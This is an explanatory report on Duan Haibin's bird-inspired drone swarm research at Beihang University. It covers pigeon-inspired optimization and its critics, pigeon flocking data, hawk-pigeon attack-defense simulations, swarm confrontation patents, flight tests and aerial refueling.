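# Duan Haibin's bird-inspired drone swarm research at Beihang University

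## Who is Duan Haibin, and how does pigeon-inspired optimization work?

Duan Haibin is a control engineer at Beihang University in Beijing who models the behaviour of pigeons, hawks and other animals to design ways of steering drones. Beihang's *Research Field* page lists him as a full professor in the School of Automation Science and Electrical Engineering and head of the Bio-Inspired Autonomous Flight Systems group. He graduated from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and joined Beihang in May 2005, according to the staff record that accompanies his paper *Biological Eagle-Eye-Based Visual Platform for Target Detection* (2018). In 2014 he won a grant from China's National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars. Beihang's *Honor and Reward* page lists three first prizes that name him first, including the Wu Wenjun award for artificial intelligence. Its *Paper* page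 lists his books on swarm control (2018), vision modelled on the eagle's eye (2021), pigeon-inspired optimization (2023) and aerial refueling (2024). An undated university profile credits him with more than 70 publications, which is probably too low by now, since the university's research portal shows five papers dated 2026 alone.

Much of this work concerns swarms, which Chinese texts often call clusters. A swarm is a group of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) that coordinate with one another, so that no pilot has to fly each one separately. A central computer could direct them all, but the group would then depend on that computer and on every radio link to it. Bird flocks have no central controller. In *仿鸟群智能的有人/无人机共融自主控制*, a book on teams of crewed aircraft and drones with a preface from August 2025, Duan argues that flocks adapt to changing surroundings through local interaction,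 though the birds are not all connected to one another and no single bird is very agile. He dates his own research on the idea to 2006.

Duan's best-known method, pigeon-inspired optimization (PIO), is based on how pigeons find their way home. Duan and Qiao (2014) introduced the algorithm in *Pigeon-inspired optimization* and applied it to planning the paths of flying robots. PIO is a metaheuristic, a general search procedure that looks for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Its "pigeons" are candidate solutions inside a computer, not drones, so an engineer can use PIO for a single aircraft or for problems that don't involve aircraft.

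### The two stages of the search

Homing pigeons seem to use several cues to navigate. In *Predator-Prey Pigeon-Inspired Optimization for UAV Three-Dimensional Path Planning*, Zhang and Duan (2014) cite evidence that magnetic particles send signals from a pigeon's nose to its brain, that the sun's height helps pigeons navigate, and that pigeons will follow roads, railways and rivers instead of flying straight to their destination. Pigeon-inspired optimization (PIO) models the use of the magnetic field and the sun in a "map and compass" stage, and the use of roads and rivers in a "landmark" stage.

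Suppose a problem has $D$ unknown numbers. Any choice of those numbers is a point in $D$-dimensional space, and a cost function, a formula in which lower is better, scores each point. PIO scatters $N_P$ candidates at random, gives each a random velocity and scores them. In the map-and-compass stage it then repeats two updates:

$$V_i(t) = V_i(t-1)\,e^{-Rt} + \text{rand}\cdot\left(X_g - X_i(t-1)\right)$$

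$$X_i(t) = X_i(t-1) + V_i(t)$$

$X_i(t)$ is the position of candidate $i$ at iteration $t$, and $V_i(t)$ is its velocity, the step it takes in that iteration. $X_g$ is the best position any candidate has found so far, and rand is a random number between 0 and 1. $R$, the map and compass factor, is also between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the old velocity fades. In each iteration, a candidate moves a random fraction of the way towards the current best position and keeps a shrinking fraction of its previous velocity.

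After a fixed number of iterations the landmark stage takes over. It sorts the candidates by cost, drops the worse half, and draws the rest towards a weighted centre:

$$N_P(t) = \frac{N_P(t-1)}{2}, \qquad X_c(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i X_i(t)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{f(X_i(t)) + \varepsilon}$$

$$X_i(t) = X_i(t-1) + \text{rand}\cdot\left(X_c(t) - X_i(t-1)\right)$$

$N_P(t)$ is the number of remaining candidates, $X_c(t)$ the centre, $f$ the cost function and $w_i$ the weight of candidate $i$. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight finite when the cost is zero. Candidates with lower costs have larger weights, so the centre shifts towards them.

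A one-dimensional case shows both stages at work. Let the cost be $(x-4)^2$, so that the right answer is 4, and start four candidates at 0, 2, 5 and 9 with zero velocity. Their costs are 16, 4, 1 and 25, which makes 5 the best. With every random factor at 0.5, each candidate moves half of the way to 5, and the new positions are 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 7. Their costs are now 2.25, 0.25, 1 and 9. The landmark stage keeps 3.5 and 5. With $\varepsilon = 1$ for easy arithmetic, their weights are $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and $1/2 = 0.5$, and the centre is

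$$\frac{0.8 \times 3.5 + 0.5 \times 5}{0.8 + 0.5} = \frac{5.3}{1.3} \approx 4.08.$$

Half a step towards it takes the two survivors to about 3.79 and 4.54, on either side of the answer.

The centre formula above follows *Metropolis criterion pigeon-inspired optimization for multi-UAV swarm controller* (2024). Zhang and Duan include an extra factor of $N_P$ in the denominator, as do Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Pigeon-Inspired Optimization Algorithm*, a review of the field. That version cannot be right, because dividing by $\sum w_i$ already makes the weights sum to one, and dividing again by the number of candidates pulls the result towards zero. In the example, the centre would fall from 4.08 to 2.04, which does not lie between the two points being averaged. With 75 survivors, it would be one seventy-fifth of the true centre.

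A programmer who copied the misprint might not notice, because many textbook test problems have their best answer at exactly zero, including four of the five test functions in *Metropolis criterion pigeon-inspired optimization for multi-UAV swarm controller*. That paper gives the correct formula, so the misprint does not explain its results, but readers of PIO benchmarks have reason to check which formula the program used.

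The equations also show a weakness in PIO. With $R$ at 0.2, the factor $e^{-Rt}$ is 0.82 at the first iteration, 0.37 at the fifth and 0.14 at the tenth. These factors multiply together over successive iterations, so the old velocity soon vanishes. In one dimension, a candidate can then only land between its present position and $X_g$, so the flock shrinks towards whatever good point it found early. If that point is a local optimum, a dip that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest of all, the method has almost no way to move candidates elsewhere.

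### From a drone problem to a cost function

In PIO, everything specific to a drone is in the cost function, and most of the engineering work is writing that function.

Zhang and Duan's path planner is a clear case. A candidate is a list of waypoints joined by straight segments, so a route with ten free waypoints is a point in 30 dimensions. The terrain is a mathematical surface, and the danger zones are cylinders, each with a centre and a radius. The cost of a route is the sum of six terms:

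- Length: one minus the ratio of the straight-line distance to the distance flown.
- Altitude: the average height of the route, scaled between the lowest and highest limits of the search space. Low flight scores better because it makes the drone harder to detect.
- Danger zones: for each cylinder, the distance flown inside it divided by its diameter.
- Power: zero if the engine can manage every segment. Otherwise a penalty $P$ plus the share of the route that it cannot manage.
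- Collision: zero if the route stays above ground, otherwise $P$ plus the share below ground.
- Fuel: zero if the fuel on board suffices, otherwise $P$ plus a term that grows with the consumption.

$P$ has to exceed 3, the cost of the worst route that the drone could fly. This splits the six terms into two classes. No saving in length can make up for a crash into a hillside, but a large enough saving can make up for crossing a danger zone. Suppose the start and goal are 100 km apart, and a 125 km route spends 5 km inside a zone 20 km wide. Length adds 0.2 to the cost and danger adds 0.25. At equal altitude, the planner will detour around the zone if the whole route stays under about 182 km, and cut through if the detour is longer. Whoever writes the formula decides whether a drone should trade danger for distance at that rate; PIO does not affect that decision. Tong, Chen and Duan (2021),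 in *A path planning method for UAVs based on multi-objective pigeon-inspired optimisation*, treat length, sinuosity and risk as separate objectives, which makes more of that trade-off visible.

The tuning of a controller looks quite different but takes the same form. In *Metropolis criterion pigeon-inspired optimization for multi-UAV swarm controller* one drone leads and another has to hold a set position relative to it. The follower carries three PID controllers, one each for speed, heading and pitch. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative: the controller takes the position error $e$ and issues the command

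$$K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt},$$

so that it reacts to the present error, to the accumulated error and to the rate of change. The three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ need values. If they are too low the follower lags, and if they are too high it overshoots and oscillates. Three controllers with three gains each make nine numbers, so a candidate is a point in nine dimensions, and its cost comes from the gap between where the follower is and where it should be. PIO searches for nine numbers that keep this gap small.

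Here PIO is a design tool that finds the gains, which an ordinary controller then uses to fly the drone. Dou and Duan similarly used it to set the parameters of a controller that predicts the aircraft's motion a short time ahead, in *Pigeon inspired optimization approach to model prediction control for unmanned air vehicles*.

### What the tests compared, and what later versions repair

In 2014 Duan and Qiao compared PIO with standard differential evolution, an established metaheuristic that makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third. The test problem was planning a flying robot's path among sources of threat. In their abstract, they report faster convergence and a better global search "in various cases" but don't say how large the advantage was. In the same year, Zhang and Duan ran 150 candidates for up to 200 iterations on a route from (10, 16) to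 (55, 100) over simulated terrain. They plotted how the cost function fell for basic PIO, their own variant, and particle swarm optimization (PSO), the best-known method of this family. The variant did best, but they show only one curve per algorithm and no average over repeated runs. Since all three algorithms draw random numbers, part of the gap could be luck.

Researchers soon developed many variants of PIO. *Advancements in pigeon-inspired optimization and its variants* (2019) sorted them into four categories, and Zhou and colleagues put the growth in publications since 2020 at 37.2% a year. Many of the variants address one of two faults.

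Zhang and Duan found two weaknesses in the algorithm within months of the original paper. The search tended to settle in a local optimum before the map-and-compass stage ended, and the landmark stage then halved the flock so fast that the stage contributed little. Halving reduces 150 candidates to one in seven iterations, after which the stage has no candidates left to remove. Their variant runs both stages together in every iteration, keeps a constant share of the flock in the landmark step, and smoothly increases that step's weight. To counter local optima, they added a "predator" modelled on the worst solution in the flock, which pushes the other candidates away and keeps them spread out.

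In basic PIO, a candidate always moves to its next position. The 2024 Metropolis variant first compares the objective values of the current and next positions, which the search tries to minimize. It accepts any improvement, and accepts a rise of $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on. A rise of 1 has a 61% chance of acceptance at $T = 2$ and less than 1% at $T = 0.2$, so a candidate can escape a shallow local minimum early in the search but rarely later. The rule comes from simulated annealing, an older metaheuristic, and the variant also uses a correction from a modified form of PSO.

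Gong, Mei and Duan (2025), in *Pigeon-inspired optimization with Cauchy disturbance for multi-UAV formation control*, address the same fault by adding random jumps. They draw the jumps from a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, so most jumps are small but very large ones are far more common than under a bell curve. A large jump can move a candidate away from a local optimum. They used the method to tune a formation controller for drones whose communication links change during flight. They also prove that the formation will reach agreement if there is always a path from at least one drone to all the others and the links do not switch too often. This guarantee comes from the control law rather than from PIO, which they used only to choose the law's parameters.

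In 2026, Zhou and colleagues listed premature convergence and the rapid shrinking of the flock among the main problems that future work should fix.

### Is it a new algorithm?

PIO is one of many optimization algorithms named after animals. The bibliography of *A 2020 taxonomy of algorithms inspired on living beings behavior* (2021) includes optimizers named after swallows, hoopoes, sparrows, chickens, crows, Egyptian vultures, Harris's hawks, falcons, eagles and penguins. *Comprehensive Taxonomies of Nature- and Bio-inspired Optimization* (2020), which lists PIO beside methods named after cockroaches, locusts, meerkats and mosquitoes, distinguishes what inspired such algorithms from how they actually behave. The distinction matters because two methods named after different animals may search in nearly the same way. Critics complain that many of these algorithms are known procedures with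 new names, and that their inventors test them against weak rivals.

The renaming charge is easy to check for PIO, because PSO is so simple. In PSO each candidate remembers the best position that it has itself visited, $P_i$, and also knows the group's best, $X_g$. Its update has three terms:

$$V_i(t) = w\,V_i(t-1) + c_1 r_1\left(P_i - X_i(t-1)\right) + c_2 r_2\left(X_g - X_i(t-1)\right)$$

The inertia weight $w$ and the acceleration constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are settings, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1.

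| Term | PSO | PIO |
|---|---|---|
| Old velocity | multiplied by $w$, often constant or slowly falling | multiplied by $e^{-Rt}$, which falls fast |
| Pull towards the candidate's own best | $c_1 r_1 (P_i - X_i)$ | absent |
| Pull towards the group's best | $c_2 r_2 (X_g - X_i)$ | the same, with $c_2 = 1$ |
| New position | old position plus velocity | the same |
| Closing stage | none in the standard form | halve the flock and move to a weighted centre |

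PIO's map-and-compass stage is thus PSO with $w = e^{-Rt}$, $c_1 = 0$ and $c_2 = 1$. It does not model a magnetic field or the sun. Each candidate heads for the best position the flock has found so far, whereas a real pigeon knows where home is. Setting $c_1 = 0$ also removes the pull towards each candidate's own best position. This matters because that pull helps keep candidates apart in PSO, and PIO's main weakness is that they bunch together too soon.

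The landmark stage does differ substantially from standard PSO, although keeping the better half and averaging it by quality are both old techniques in evolutionary computation. Zhang and Duan found that this stage has little effect, so it is an awkward basis for a claim of novelty.

The papers above tested their algorithms against weak rivals. Duan and Qiao used standard differential evolution, Zhang and Duan used basic PIO and PSO, and the Metropolis paper used basic PIO and a genetic algorithm, a type of method that dates from 1975. Tong, Wei and Shi (2022), in *Fractional Order Darwinian Pigeon-Inspired Optimization for Multi-UAV Swarm Controller*, published in a journal that Duan edits, used basic PIO and differential evolution. None of the four compared its algorithm with CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method that learns the shape of the cost function as it runs and would be a much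 harder opponent. Basic PIO also has known faults, so any sensible repair should beat it.

Beihang University's *Pigeon-Inspired Optimization (PIO) Algorithm* page presents the method as no more complicated than PSO or differential evolution, with few parameters to set. The table supports this: PIO drops two of PSO's constants, which may help a user with little time. Zhou and colleagues point to a mathematical proof that PIO converges to the global optimum in continuous problems, but their review also treats premature convergence as the method's main practical limitation. Because the proof concerns the long run, it offers little assurance to an engineer who can run only 200 iterations.

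They also invoke the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no algorithm outperforms all others across every possible problem. The theorem justifies having more than one optimizer, but it gives no reason to think that PIO in particular suits drones. Only comparing PIO with strong competing algorithms on drone problems could show that.

PIO's wide use is better evidence, at least that people find it serviceable. Beihang University's *Journal and Conference Papers* page lists applications by outside groups to wastewater treatment, heart-signal classification, solar panels and network intrusion detection. The list also includes some papers that don't belong, such as one on chemical extraction from pigeon peas and another on detecting fertile pigeon eggs. An engineer who wants nine workable gains for a formation controller can get them from PIO, whether or not it deserves its own name, and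 could very likely get them from PSO as well.

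## How do the flocking and hawk-pigeon models steer a swarm?

In a swarm without a central computer, each drone needs rules for reacting to the drones around it. Duan's group takes many of these rules from pigeons, and GPS loggers have let researchers check how pigeons fly together.

### Leaders and followers in a pigeon flock

Most early models of flocking treated all members as equal. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues tested that assumption on 13 homing pigeons in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks* (2010). Each bird carried a 16-gram logger that recorded its position five times a second. Flocks of up to ten birds made 11 flights around their home loft and four flights back to it from about 14 km away.

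To find out who followed whom, the researchers compared the birds' directions of flight with a time lag:

$$C_{ij}(\tau) = \langle \mathbf{v}_i(t)\cdot\mathbf{v}_j(t+\tau)\rangle$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i(t)$ is the direction of bird $i$ at time $t$, and the angle brackets mean an average over the flight. The product is 1 when the two directions match and lower when they differ. If the average peaks at a lag of 0.4 seconds, bird $j$ tends to take the direction bird $i$ had 0.4 seconds earlier, so $i$ leads that pair.

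About 63% of the pairs had a clear leader, and followers copied a change of direction after 0.37 seconds on average. The pairs also formed a ranking. In 12 of the 15 flights, no chain of followers looped back to its start. High-ranking birds tended to fly near the front, and birds that led around the loft also tended to lead on the way home. The ranks were averages, though, because a bird's influence rose and fell during a flight.

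The loggers' positions were accurate to one or two metres, which is good enough for directions but too coarse to show how the birds were arranged within the flock. Nagy and colleagues therefore provide very little evidence about how a pigeon keeps its distance, though their evidence about which birds it follows is good. They tracked flocks of up to ten birds and suggest that larger flocks might contain hierarchies within hierarchies, but they did not test this.

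### From the flock to flocking rules

In a 2024 review, Duan and four co-authors divide bird-inspired swarm control into three problems: the hierarchy of the group, how its members interact, and the behaviour that results. The pigeon data mainly concern the hierarchy. A controller that copies this hierarchy makes each drone respond more strongly to higher-ranked drones than to lower-ranked ones. Only the top drone, or the top few, need route information, and the rest get it from their own leaders.

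This saves communication but adds delay. If each drone reacted as slowly as a pigeon, a turn would take about 1.1 seconds to pass down three links, and at 20 metres per second the last drone would fly another 22 metres in the old direction. Drones can react faster, but the delay still grows with the length of the chain. If the ranks are fixed, losing a high-ranking drone also cuts off every drone that follows it, a weakness the birds seem to avoid.

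Flocking models generally control spacing with two rules: each member matches its neighbours' velocity, and it moves away from neighbours that are too close and towards those that are too far away. In a survey of earlier work, *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons* (Islam, 2026) notes some evidence that pigeons adjust their distance in this way. Later research found that pigeon flocks switch between a hierarchical mode and an egalitarian one depending on the route. Duan's group has built such a switch into a flocking controller for drones that fly among obstacles.

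Obstacles make the problem harder because the rules begin to conflict. A drone that swerves around a tree may have to leave its neighbours or crowd them. In *A multi-objective pigeon-inspired optimization approach to UAV distributed flocking among obstacles*, Qiu and Duan (2020) treat this as an optimization problem and divide it among the drones. If ten drones had three objectives each, a central computer would have to balance 30 objectives at once, while a drone planning only for itself would balance three. However, choices that are sensible for each drone can still be poor for the group, as when several drones head for the same gap.

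Qiu and Duan also separate hard constraints, which a drone must satisfy, from soft ones, which it satisfies as well as it can. For example, keeping a minimum distance from obstacles would naturally be a hard constraint, and matching the neighbours' speed a soft one. The large penalty in Zhang and Duan's path planner had a similar purpose, but it was one term in a single cost function. Qiu and Duan chose a multi-objective form of PIO for the search because a small drone has little computing power. This method seeks a set of compromises, none of which is better than another on every objective.

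Ruan and Duan (2020) changed that search so that each candidate solution learns from a better candidate, not necessarily the best one. This should reduce the bunching that occurs in basic PIO. In a simulation of five drones in a complex obstacle field, their method converged better than an improved multi-objective PIO and an improved genetic algorithm. Because the simulation used only five drones, it is stronger evidence for the search method than for how well it scales to larger swarms.

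In *Pigeon-Inspired UAV Swarm Control and Planning Within a Virtual Tube*, Lei, She and Quan (2025) avoid much of the conflict by planning first. They use PIO to find a curved, obstacle-free corridor, and a controller modelled on the pigeon hierarchy then steers the drones within it. The flocking rules no longer have to account for trees, but the planner requires the trees' locations.

All of these rules need fresh information about neighbours, which a drone gets by radio or from its own sensors. If a link fails, the drone reacts to a neighbour's old position. Gong and colleagues designed their formation controller for changing links, but deliberate jamming could break the conditions its guarantee depends on.

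Islam, of University College Dublin, tries to recover the rules from the flight data of Nagy and colleagues instead of writing them by hand. In her model, each follower tracks the path of one bird just ahead, a fraction of a second late, and is penalized for tracking errors and effort. The method finds the penalty weights that would make the recorded flight nearly optimal. It learns only these weights. Islam fixes the leader-follower pairs in advance, and her objective function has no separate term for keeping a safe distance. The timing is coarse, because seven of the nine delays are 0.2 seconds, a single step of the GPS logger.

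### Hawks that defend and pigeons that attack

The hawk-pigeon model adds an opponent. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (Ruan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which Duan co-wrote, studies a target-attacker-defender game, a mathematical contest in which attackers try to reach a target and defenders try to intercept them. The defenders are the hawks, and their attack and pursuit tactics are based on how hawks hunt. The attackers follow a model of how a group of pigeons flies home, with the target in place of the loft.

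The bird names describe how a side moves, not its mission. In *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (He, Huo and colleagues, 2022), also from Duan's group, the attackers follow rules based on hunting hawks and the defenders follow rules based on pigeons under threat. A formula scores each side's advantage to determine which side attacks and which defends.

In the 2023 model, each defender makes its own decisions, which is meant to let the method scale to large swarms. But if defenders cannot tell which attackers their neighbours are chasing, several may go after the same one and leave another free. Researchers at Beihang have also combined distributed movement with central allocation of targets, which avoids this duplication but makes the swarm depend on one computer and its links again.

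Many swarm models treat a drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction. Ruan and colleagues convert acceleration commands into inputs for an aircraft model with six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation, so a drone has to bank or pitch before it can turn. This makes the simulated flight more realistic, but it doesn't show whether the drones can find or hit their opponents.

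They then work out a "victory zone" from the time an interception takes, and draw it with isochrones, lines that join points with equal times. Suppose an attacker is 600 metres from the target and flies straight at it at 20 metres per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. The defender must intercept it before then. Repeating the calculation for many starting positions gives a map of where the defence succeeds.

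Such a map is accurate only if the defender knows the attacker's position and speed and correctly assumes where it will go next. If the attacker in the example can fly at 25 metres per second, it arrives after 24 seconds and beats the defender that seemed certain to win. Real defenders have to estimate the attacker's position, speed and path with sensors that can miss small drones or mistake decoys for them. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2024) treat this harder problem as a research field of its own in *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*.

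Ruan and colleagues report that their method outperformed state-of-the-art methods for this kind of game in win rate, number of captures and activity time. This is a tougher comparison than most of those for PIO, since the competing methods were built for the task. But a high win rate is limited evidence of how the method would perform in a real fight. Capture in these games usually means coming within a set distance, so the simulation leaves out missed shots and warheads that fail to explode. The attackers also follow a model that the same researchers wrote, whereas a human opponent who noticed how the hawks choose their prey could send a decoy first.

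One answer to the second problem is to assume that the opponent plays as well as possible. Tong, Duan and Wei (2024) do this for a three-dimensional hawk-pigeon pursuit in *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method*. They prove that their game has a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. They also divide the drones into groups and assign them tasks, and report good results in simulation. *Coordinated target defense for multi-UAVs based on exponentially averaged momentum pigeon-inspired optimization*, by Duan, Tong and Liu, applies similar mathematics to target defence. They derive the boundary of the region that each drone dominates and use PIO to find the best point to aim for. In simulation, their version of PIO did better than a genetic algorithm and PSO.

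A saddle point protects a defender against clever play within the researchers' game, but not against an opponent with a faster drone, a jammer or some other option that the equations leave out.

### Fifty against fifty

Beihang University's 2021 patent application *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (CN112269396A), with Duan as first inventor, describes a larger battle between 50 red and 50 blue drones. Blue searches for red's single base and tries to strike it, while red tries to intercept. The inventors ran the example in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, on one computer with 8 GB of memory.

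One layer of the method controls how the drones move during the fight, and the other selects strategies for attack and defence. To select strategies, the inventors build a payoff matrix, a table that scores every combination of a red strategy and a blue one. They then solve it for a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with calculated probabilities.

An invented example shows why randomness helps. Red can guard the north or south of its base, and blue can attack from either side. The numbers are red's chances of stopping the attack.

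| | Blue attacks north | Blue attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Red guards north | 80% | 20% |
| Red guards south | 40% | 60% |

If red always guards the north, blue will learn to attack from the south, and red will stop only 20% of the attacks. If red always guards the south, blue will attack from the north, and red will stop 40%. If red instead chooses at random, guarding the north a quarter of the time and the south otherwise, its chance of stopping a northern attack is $0.25 \times 80 + 0.75 \times 40 = 50\%$, and its chance of stopping a southern one is $0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 60 = 50\%$. Blue cannot push red below 50%, even if it knows these probabilities. Blue does best by choosing its side at random, attacking each half of the time.

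The guarantee depends on the numbers in the table. If guarding the north actually stops only half of the northern attacks, red's chance against them drops to 42.5%, and blue can exploit the error. In a simulation, the programmer supplies the scores or the formula behind them, and so decides how reliable the weapons are. In a real fight, red would have to estimate the scores from little data, and blue might attack from a direction that isn't in the table, such as the east.

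A second application, Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster confrontation control method*, published in May 2021, treats the choice of targets as a dynamic game, in which the situation changes as the two sides act. It searches for a good allocation using a form of PIO in which candidate solutions compete and learn. Such a search becomes more useful as the number of drones grows. With 50 drones a side, there are $50^{50}$ ways to assign one target to each drone, too many to check one by one.

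### The five-against-five test

The best-known hawk-pigeon result is a much smaller contest, in which five hawks destroyed five pigeons in 5.3 seconds. It reached a wide audience through a Wall Street Journal article. CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the article to January 24, 2026. According to Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons*, which retells the article, engineers trained defending drones to pick out and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, as a hawk selects its prey. The attackers learned to evade them as pigeons do. The work received a patent in April 2024.

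The patent remains unidentified because the retelling gives its month but no number or inventor. It can't be assumed to be the 2021 application, which has 50 drones a side and appeared more than three years earlier. The patent may not be Duan's, since BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons* attributes the work to engineers at Beihang, where other groups study similar problems. For example, *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation* (Chi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) drew on group hunting in nature and does not list Duan as a co-author. The choice of hawks and pigeons makes a link to his group likely but not certain.

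The accounts also don't make clear whether any drones flew. DroneXL (2026) describes "controlled testing", which could mean a flight or a simulation, though a simulation is much more likely. Tong and colleagues, He and colleagues, and the 2021 application all used simulations to test their hawk-pigeon methods. The reported time also suggests a simulation. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 106 metres in 5.3 seconds, so five real interceptions would have had to happen almost at once and at very short range.

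The 5.3-second figure means little without the test conditions, including how far apart the two sides started, how fast each could fly, whether the hawks knew where every pigeon was, and what counted as a kill. Halving the starting distance, for example, could roughly halve the time with no change in tactics. Until someone identifies the patent, the figure can't be used to judge how such drones would perform in combat.

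### What learning adds

The newest work replaces some of the fixed rules with machine learning. The review *Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* describes three ways to combine animal-inspired rules with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. The network can tune the numbers in a rule, generate new rules, or reassign roles within the swarm as conditions change. However, Chi and colleagues point out that training time for existing methods of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the swarm, and they looked to group hunting for a solution.

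*Swarm Maneuver Decision Method Based on Learning-Aided Evolutionary Pigeon-Inspired Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a neural network to PIO. The simulated aircraft choose from 21 basic manoeuvres, and a formula scores each situation by the angle, distance, speed and height of the two sides. As PIO searches, the program records the changes that improved a candidate. The network trains on those records and then proposes further changes. It learns how to search for a good manoeuvre rather than how a particular enemy behaves.

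Sun and colleagues, a Beihang group that does not include Duan, report an average win rate 36.7% higher than that of similar algorithms. If a rival algorithm won half of its fights, theirs would win 68% if the figure is a relative increase, or 87% if it is a difference in percentage points. Either would be a large gain, but the result comes from a simulation in which the scoring formula takes the enemy's position, speed and height as known, and missile range is a given function of the angle of approach.

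Another Beihang group has started to relax the assumption of a predictable opponent. In a patent granted in May 2026, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to find the area in which defenders can win when there are obstacles. A patent application by Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), published a week later, covers a contest against an opponent whose strategy is unknown, but its method still starts by acquiring the position and speed of the opposing aircraft.

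## What has been flown, and what has only been simulated?

Engineers usually test a flight controller in four settings, each closer to real use than the last. In a computer simulation, equations represent the aircraft, the air and the sensors. A hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects some real equipment, such as a camera or a flight computer, to a simulated flight, and can reveal slow processing or poor images. An indoor flight adds motors, batteries and real airflow, but usually no wind. An outdoor flight adds gusts, changing light and errors in satellite navigation.

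Much of the group's swarm work has so far been tested only in simulation. This includes Zhang and Duan's path planner, the five-drone obstacle course of Ruan and Duan, and the hawk-pigeon methods of Tong, He and their colleagues. More recently, in *Phase Transition Control of UAV Swarm Based on Bird-inspired Self-propelled Mechanism* (2025), Duan, You and colleagues simulated a method that switches a swarm between two patterns of motion, using a term that imitates the pull of a nest. They first proved that both patterns are stable.

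An outdoor flight with two drones can be more realistic than a simulation but less complete, because it may leave out the hardest part of the task. A simulation can cover the whole task, but with simplified physics. This difference matters most for the group's refueling work.

### Obstacle avoidance and formation flight

In the clearest flight test of a pigeon rule, Huo, Duan and colleagues (2019) flew quadrotors, drones with four rotors, through an area with several obstacles (*Live-fly experimentation for pigeon-inspired obstacle avoidance of quadrotor unmanned aerial vehicles*). Their model is based on how pigeons choose a path through obstacles. The birds favour the largest gap but also prefer to turn as little as possible. If there is a 3-metre gap 40 degrees to the left and a 2-metre gap 5 degrees to the right, the choice depends on how much weight is given to a wider gap and how much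 to a smaller turn.

Huo and colleagues report that simulations and flights showed the "viability and superiority" of the method, but their abstract gives no figures. *Novel Pigeon-inspired 3D Obstacle Detection and Avoidance Maneuver for Multi-UAV Systems* (Ahmadvand, Sharif and Banad, 2025) mentions an earlier test of a pigeon-inspired avoidance model on four quadrotors, which is probably this one. Four aircraft are enough to show that the rule can work with real motors and delays, but too few to show what happens when dozens of drones head for the same gap.

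Cao, Lee and colleagues (2019), including Duan, presented *Quadrotor Swarm Flight Experimentation Inspired by Pigeon Flock Topology* at a control conference in Edinburgh. Topology here means which members of a group respond to which others, a pattern that Nagy and colleagues measured in real flocks.

Fixed-wing aircraft are harder to keep in formation because they can't stop and hover while they correct an error. They also have to bank to turn. In a level, coordinated turn, where the aircraft doesn't slip sideways, the radius is

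$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\phi},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\phi$ the bank angle and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A leader that flies at 20 metres per second and banks at 30 degrees turns with a radius of about 71 metres. A follower 10 metres further out has to fly at 22.8 metres per second and bank at 33 degrees to stay beside it. A follower 10 metres further in has to slow to 17.2 metres per second, which may be close to the speed at which its wings stop producing enough lift.

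Wu, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed a guidance law for such turns and tested it in real leader-follower flights, reported in *Experimentation on Leader-Following Formation for Fixed-Wing UAVs*. They conclude that the law and their experimental platform worked, but their abstract gives no position errors. Duan is not an author of that paper, but the following month he, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2024) presented *Fixed-wing UAVs Formation Flight Experiments with Intelligent Autonomous System Teaching Platforms* at an IEEE control conference in Reykjavík. Since the authors and subject overlap, the two papers may describe some of the same flights, and it is unsafe to count them as independent confirmation.

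Duan's book on mixed teams of crewed aircraft and drones suggests that the group ran more ambitious outdoor tests. Duan writes in the preface that they carried out integrated flight tests on a platform built for such teams. The book's section on flight tests covers pages 285 to 289, after about 12 pages on a three-dimensional simulator and its results. The preface does not say how many aircraft were used or whether any had a pilot on board.

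Press statements add little to this record. At a drone conference in Beijing in July 2025, Duan told Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that China had moved from following other countries in bio-inspired sensing to matching or even leading them, but he offered no flight data. He also named sensing, control and self-organizing radio networks, all of which a swarm in combat would need, as problems drones still face.

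### Why is docking hard?

Drones can stay in the air longer if they refuel in flight, and Duan's group has worked on the two main ways to do it. In probe-and-drogue refueling, the tanker trails a hose with a basket, the drogue, on the end, and the receiving aircraft steers a probe into it. In boom refueling, the tanker extends a rigid tube into a socket on the receiver. In *Robust Cooperative Target Detection for a Vision-Based UAVs Autonomous Aerial Refueling Platform* (2019), Duan, Xin and Chen note that the US Navy uses the drogue and the US Air Force uses the boom.

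A drogue is hard to hit because it hangs on a flexible hose in the tanker's wake and moves with gusts. The receiving aircraft also pushes air ahead of its nose, and this "bow wave" can move the drogue aside just as the probe arrives. A pilot or computer that aims at the drogue's present position may therefore miss, even with a perfect measurement. Du, Zhu and colleagues (2023), another Chinese team, call docking the stage of refueling that demands the most precision and is the hardest to control.

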